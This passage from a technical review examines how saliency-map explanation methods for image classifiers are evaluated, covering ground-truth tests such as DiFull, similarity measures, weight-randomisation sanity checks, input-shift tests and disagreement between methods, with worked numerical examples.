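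All the methods scored lowest on correctness. This measure, like the single-patch deletion score, can miss redundant evidence and favours maps made by removing one part at a time. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also defines its correct answers by intervening on the input, so it favours methods that use similar interventions.

### Checking the deletion tests themselves

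Known answers can also show which ordinary tests to trust. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the background could not have helped much, and the correct map was the shape itself.

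One study made maps with ten methods and checked how well each test's scores agreed with the maps' similarity to the correct answer. Average drop, a common test that dims each pixel according to the map and measures the loss of confidence, agreed least, and did so again on FunnyBirds. On ImageNet, it also scored a map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels about the same as real maps. ROAD, which fills in removed pixels by interpolation, correctly gave that map a low score.

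A combination of ROAD with two other measures agreed best with the correct answers on the shapes, but did no better than ROAD alone on FunnyBirds. One of the added measures rewards small maps, which is an advantage when the correct answer is a small shape. The correct answer is also not entirely certain, because Domeniconi and colleagues treat any importance on the background as an error, even though the background visible inside an empty circle distinguishes it from a filled one.

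### Cells that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues removed the uncertainty from the grid test by changing the network. In their setting, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. A photograph in one cell therefore cannot affect another cell's output, so a map explaining one cell's output is certainly wrong if it marks any other cell as important. To test whether methods make this mistake when two cells look alike to the classifier, they put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells and asked for an explanation of the top-left output.

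Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted both photographs. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, then multiplies that average by the activations. Suppose a channel responds to dogs with an activation of 1 in both corners, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is 0.25, so both dogs get an importance of 0.25 and the localisation score is 0.5. LayerCAM avoids this error by multiplying the gradient and activation at each location.

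Hiding patches with a sliding square did well because covering a disconnected cell cannot change the output. The only errors came from squares that straddled two cells. With squares of 16 pixels moved 8 pixels at a time, these straddling squares affect a strip 8 pixels wide along the border.

RISE did poorly in every setting, including the ordinary grid. Rao and colleagues explain that pixels outside the target cell receive credit when they share a mask with pixels inside it. They used 1,000 masks, compared with the usual 8,000 for ResNet-50, so sampling noise must also have contributed. The scoring may also be unfair to RISE. Suppose each mask shows or hides whole cells with equal probability, and the output is 1 if the target cell is visible and 0 otherwise. With unlimited masks, RISE gives the target cell 1 and the other three 0.5 each, for a localisation score of 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. Subtracting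 the mean output, as in the correction described earlier, leaves 0.5 in the target cell and zero elsewhere, for a score of 1. If Rao and colleagues scored the raw values, part of RISE's failure came from the missing correction.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and similar methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this is weak evidence for them. The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero, so these methods would pass even if their maps inside the target cell were pure noise. On the ordinary grid, their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the target cell as inside it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot be used to judge importance within the target cell.

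*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the tests to larger networks and found the same results for the sliding square and RISE. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well. However, that method can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and the paper notes that a network could be rewritten so that relevance goes into disconnected cells.

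### The price of a certain answer

Tests with more certain answers use networks that are less like those used in practice. The pointing game works on any classifier of ordinary photographs, but it treats a person's guess about what the network uses as the right answer. Yang and Kim needed specially trained networks, FunnyBirds also needs synthetic images, and DiFull needs a network that cannot combine evidence from different parts of the picture. For tabular data, *XAI-Units* (2025) goes further, with small hand-built models whose exact attributions follow from their design. For images, it offers only a mask of the relevant shape with a narrow border.

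Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder, more realistic ones. This is often reasonable. For example, if guided backpropagation outlines a dog whether or not the classifier needs the dog, there is little reason to trust its outline of a tumour.

But a failure can also depend on the altered network, as Grad-CAM's does on DiFull. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages its last activations over the whole image before classifying it, so each channel has the same gradient at every location and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. A second dog in the image also contributes to that network's score, so highlighting both dogs is correct. Grad-CAM's error on DiFull is certain, but it does not carry over to the last layer of the network that most people would use it to explain.

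## Measuring how alike two saliency maps are

Comparing two saliency maps measures only how much they agree, and for most trained networks the correct map is unknown. Two maps that both highlight a husky's face would agree closely, but both would be wrong if the classifier relied on snow. Similarity is evidence about faithfulness only when a researcher changes something, such as the network's weights, and knows whether the map should change too.

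### Six measures

Suppose an image has four regions. Map A gives them the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and map B gives them (0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2). Researchers might compare the two maps with any of these measures:

- L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so 0 means the maps are identical.
- Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if one map is a rising straight-line function of the other.
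- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Each region's rank differs by one between A and B, which gives 1 − 6 × 4 / (4 × 15) = 0.6.
- Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair of regions. A and B agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so τ is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33.
- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked regions that the maps have in common.
- Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares the maps in small windows and averages the results.

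For windows with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σAB, the formula is

SSIM = [ (2 μA μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) ] × [ (2 σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2) ]

where C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The table treats the four regions as one window and ignores these constants.

| Measure | A and B | A and A at half strength | A and A with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
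| L2 distance | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Pearson | 0.56 | 1 | −1 |
| Spearman | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| SSIM | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Top-one overlap, ignoring sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-two overlap, ignoring sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving every value in map A preserves the explanation's ranking but changes the map almost as much in L2 distance as swapping the regions does. Researchers therefore rescale maps before using L2 distance or SSIM. Dividing by the largest value is risky because a single extreme pixel then shrinks all the other values. Reversing the signs turns evidence for a class into evidence against it, but SSIM can still be 1 because both of its factors become negative and the minus signs cancel.

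Large unimportant areas affect rank correlations most. For example, two maps of 100 regions might both have values of 1 and 0.9 in the same two regions, and independent random values below 0.01 in the other 98. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99 and the top-two overlap is complete, but the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.06, because nearly all the ranks belong to the unimportant regions. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), a study of language models, recommends Pearson correlation for this reason. SSIM has the opposite weakness, because a window that is blank in both maps scores 1. If 90% of the windows are blank in both, they alone contribute 0.9 to the average.

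Smoothness affects most of the measures. If two maps of a 100-pixel row each mark a single pixel, and the marked pixels are adjacent, the maps' Pearson correlation is −0.01. Smoothing each map with a five-pixel moving average raises the correlation to 0.79, although it adds no information about the network.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used similarity to test whether a map depends on what the network learned. They made a map, replaced the trained weights with random ones, and made the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

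The main version of this randomised-weight test scrambled the output layer first and worked down until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. The test compared the maps using SSIM, Spearman correlation with and without signs, and a measure based on edge directions.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps and their product with Grad-CAM hardly changed. On an X-ray of a child's hand, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

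With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were scrambled. The correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. This happens because both methods multiply by the image. Suppose half the pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest have value 1. Multiplying this image by two unrelated sets of normally distributed random weights gives two maps with an expected Pearson correlation of zero. After taking absolute values, the correlation is 0.47, because the black pixels are zero in both maps.

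Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training examples. The gradient maps again differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. The guided backpropagation maps differed too, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, so a reader could easily take them for sensible explanations.

The result can also depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, so the earlier failure of guided backpropagation does not generalize to every task.

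### Noise and the order of scrambling

A map of pure noise passes the randomised-weight test perfectly, because two independent samples of noise are unrelated. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that this makes the test less reliable for ranking methods. When the covariance is zero, the second factor of SSIM falls to C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2), which is close to zero. Spearman correlation and squared error have the same problem. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps may differ after the weights are randomised partly because they were already noisy.

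The order in which layers are randomized also matters. When only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomization. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If one of two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as active as the other, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching that total.

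Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the 2026 brain MRI study, in which LayerCAM's maps hardly changed after the researchers randomised only the classifier's final weights.

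Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradient methods when blurred patches replaced the highest-ranked regions. This result does not show that guided backpropagation depends on the trained weights, because a map that outlines the object can do well on such a test without depending on them. An edge detector, for example, did well when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first. Binder and colleagues accept that a faithful map should respond to the weights, but advise using the weight-randomization test only to establish whether randomizing the weights changes the map at all.

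In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) scrambled the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 one after another, starting from either the input or the output. Accuracy fell to chance after the first scrambled layer either way, but the maps changed more when scrambling began at the input. Guided backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected when scrambling began at the output, but its maps clearly changed when scrambling began at the input. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, so the order of scrambling affects how badly a method seems to fail more than it affects which methods do worst.

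They also tried to remove the advantage of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the kind of noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

Their other version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much the entropy of a map's values rises when the whole network becomes random:

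score = (entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy is calculated from a histogram, so it is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this score. But a histogram doesn't record where each value occurs. Maps A and B contain the same four numbers, so the score for a change from A to B would be zero even though the most important region is different.

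Hedström and colleagues checked whether each version of the test gives steady results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. At least one of the two new versions beat the original in each of the 16 comparisons, but neither beat it in all 16, and one win was by only 0.651 to 0.650. All ten attribution methods changed to some degree when the network became random, so they all pass if the test requires only some change.

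*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own vision transformer and found that the maps before and after scrambling the weights were more alike by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. Pearson correlation can therefore make a single method appear less sensitive to the weights, as well as make two methods appear to agree better.

### Perturbation maps of a scrambled network

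Perturbation methods use only the network's outputs, so their maps should change when scrambling the network changes how those outputs respond to masking. The few available results fit this. Phang and colleagues found that their masks became less similar as they scrambled more layers of the classifier. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), maps from a fast Shapley method lost their structure completely when a small network trained on synthetic pictures was randomized. Neither result covers RISE or a sliding square on a large network.

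Passing is weak evidence for a perturbation method, since the test doesn't measure whether the filling confused the network. Partial similarity wouldn't prove that the method ignores the weights either. In a linear model, hiding single pixels with black gives exactly the gradient × input map, so the correlation of 0.47 between absolute values applies here too. More generally, a region that already matches its filling gets zero importance from any network, because hiding it changes nothing. With mean-colour filling, a plain sky would be blank in the maps from both before and after scrambling.

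RISE uses random masks, so if a scrambled network gives almost the same score under every mask, its map is mostly sampling noise. Using the same masks for the intact and scrambled networks makes their maps share this noise. New masks make the maps differ even if the network is unchanged, so a second run on the intact network with new masks would show how much difference to expect from sampling alone.

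### Two networks with the same outputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took the opposite approach to the scrambling test, changing the input in a way that should make no difference. They trained a network on handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases in a copy of the network to compensate. If a neuron computes w · x + b and the input shifts by m, the new bias is b − w · m. Both networks then have the same weights, gradients and output for each digit.

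Suppose the input is a single pixel with brightness 0.75 and the original network is f(x) = 2x. Shifting the brightness down by 1 gives −0.25, and the network becomes f(x) = 2x + 2 to compensate. The output is 1.5 in both cases, but gradient × input is 1.5 for the original and −0.5 for the shifted version.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test, although guided backpropagation had done badly with scrambled weights. Gradient × input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black baseline (the lowest value in the dataset). SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

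Kindermans and colleagues did not test perturbation methods, but the masking formula gives the answer. If the same shift m applies to the image X and the baseline image A, then

M × (X + m) + (1 − M) × (A + m) = [ M × X + (1 − M) × A ] + m

The second network therefore gives every masked image the same score as the original network does, and the same masks produce the same map. But if the software always fills with zero, the fill changes from black to white, because zero is now the brightest value. In the one-pixel example, replacing the pixel with zero lowers the output by 1.5 in the original network and raises it by 0.5 in the shifted one. Both results are correct for the fill used, so the mistake is treating zero as the same baseline in both networks.

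The most striking demonstration used a shift based on a hand-drawn cat. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several methods, including integrated gradients with a black baseline, produced maps of a digit in which the cat was visible. It relied on a fully connected network, where each first-layer neuron has its own bias. An ordinary convolutional layer uses one bias per filter for the whole image, so it can cancel a uniform shift (except near padded borders) but not a cat-shaped one. Someone who controls the preprocessing could still subtract the cat in an extra step.

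### How much methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results conflicted. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the values themselves could not be compared between methods.

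Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. The table shows their values for maps A and B, with k = 2, and their averages for LIME and Kernel SHAP on a ResNet-18.

| Measure | What it reports | A and B | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k in both maps | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | The same, with matching positions | 0 | 0.85 |
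| Sign agreement | The same as feature agreement, with matching signs | 1 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Matching positions and signs | 0 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 | 0.93 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed far better on images than on tables or text. But the images came from Pascal VOC, and the superpixels were that dataset's own object outlines, which usually divide an image into just a few regions. High agreement is easy to reach with so few regions to rank. Two random choices of k regions out of n share a fraction k/n of their regions on average, so top-k overlap means little unless n is also reported.

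The researchers compared maps from gradient methods pixel by pixel and found very low agreement. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is what unrelated maps would give. Adebayo and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.001 or less between real maps and random noise.

The unit of comparison changed along with the type of method, so the contrast does not show that perturbation methods agree and gradient methods do not. Pixel ranks include the order of thousands of unimportant pixels, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also measure different things. Averaging all the maps over the same regions before comparing them would separate these causes of disagreement.

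Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, make a similar point about feature importance over a whole dataset. Methods that measure different quantities may rank features differently, so a mismatch does not by itself mean that one of them is wrong. Practitioners still have to choose between methods, and few have a good way to do so. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues using a model of reoffending risk, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the disagreement.

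### Agreement from a shared cause

Methods can agree because they share a baseline image. In the linear models that Picard and colleagues studied, RISE, single-pixel hiding and two gradient methods all rank the pixels identically when the baseline is black. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because all four methods calculate the same comparison with black in different ways.

Two methods that use the same filling can make the same error on a real network. Suppose 80% of the variation in each map comes from the network mistaking grey patches for objects, and the rest is independent noise. The maps will have a correlation of 0.8 even though neither shows what the network uses in the intact photograph. Repeating both methods with a blurred filling would expose the problem if each method's new map correlated poorly with its old one.

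Smoothing both maps makes chance agreement more likely. The correlation between two unrelated maps with 50,176 independent pixels each is typically within 0.005 of zero. If each map has only 49 independent cells, as in a 7 × 7 grid, the correlation is typically within about 0.14 of zero, and enlarging the maps to full size doesn't narrow that range. Random noise used for calibration should therefore be as smooth as the maps being compared.

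*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanation methods a training objective, and *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* also adjusts training to increase it. Such training may produce networks that are easier to explain, but the higher agreement can't then serve as an independent check on the maps.

Agreement between two methods is more convincing when they use different baselines and divide up the image differently. It must also be specific to the prediction. In the photograph of sheep and a cow, for instance, a researcher could compare the "cow" maps from two methods, then compare one of them with the same method's "sheep" map. If the "cow" and "sheep" maps are as alike as the two "cow" maps, the agreement may come from the layout of the photograph and is weak evidence of why the network predicted "cow".
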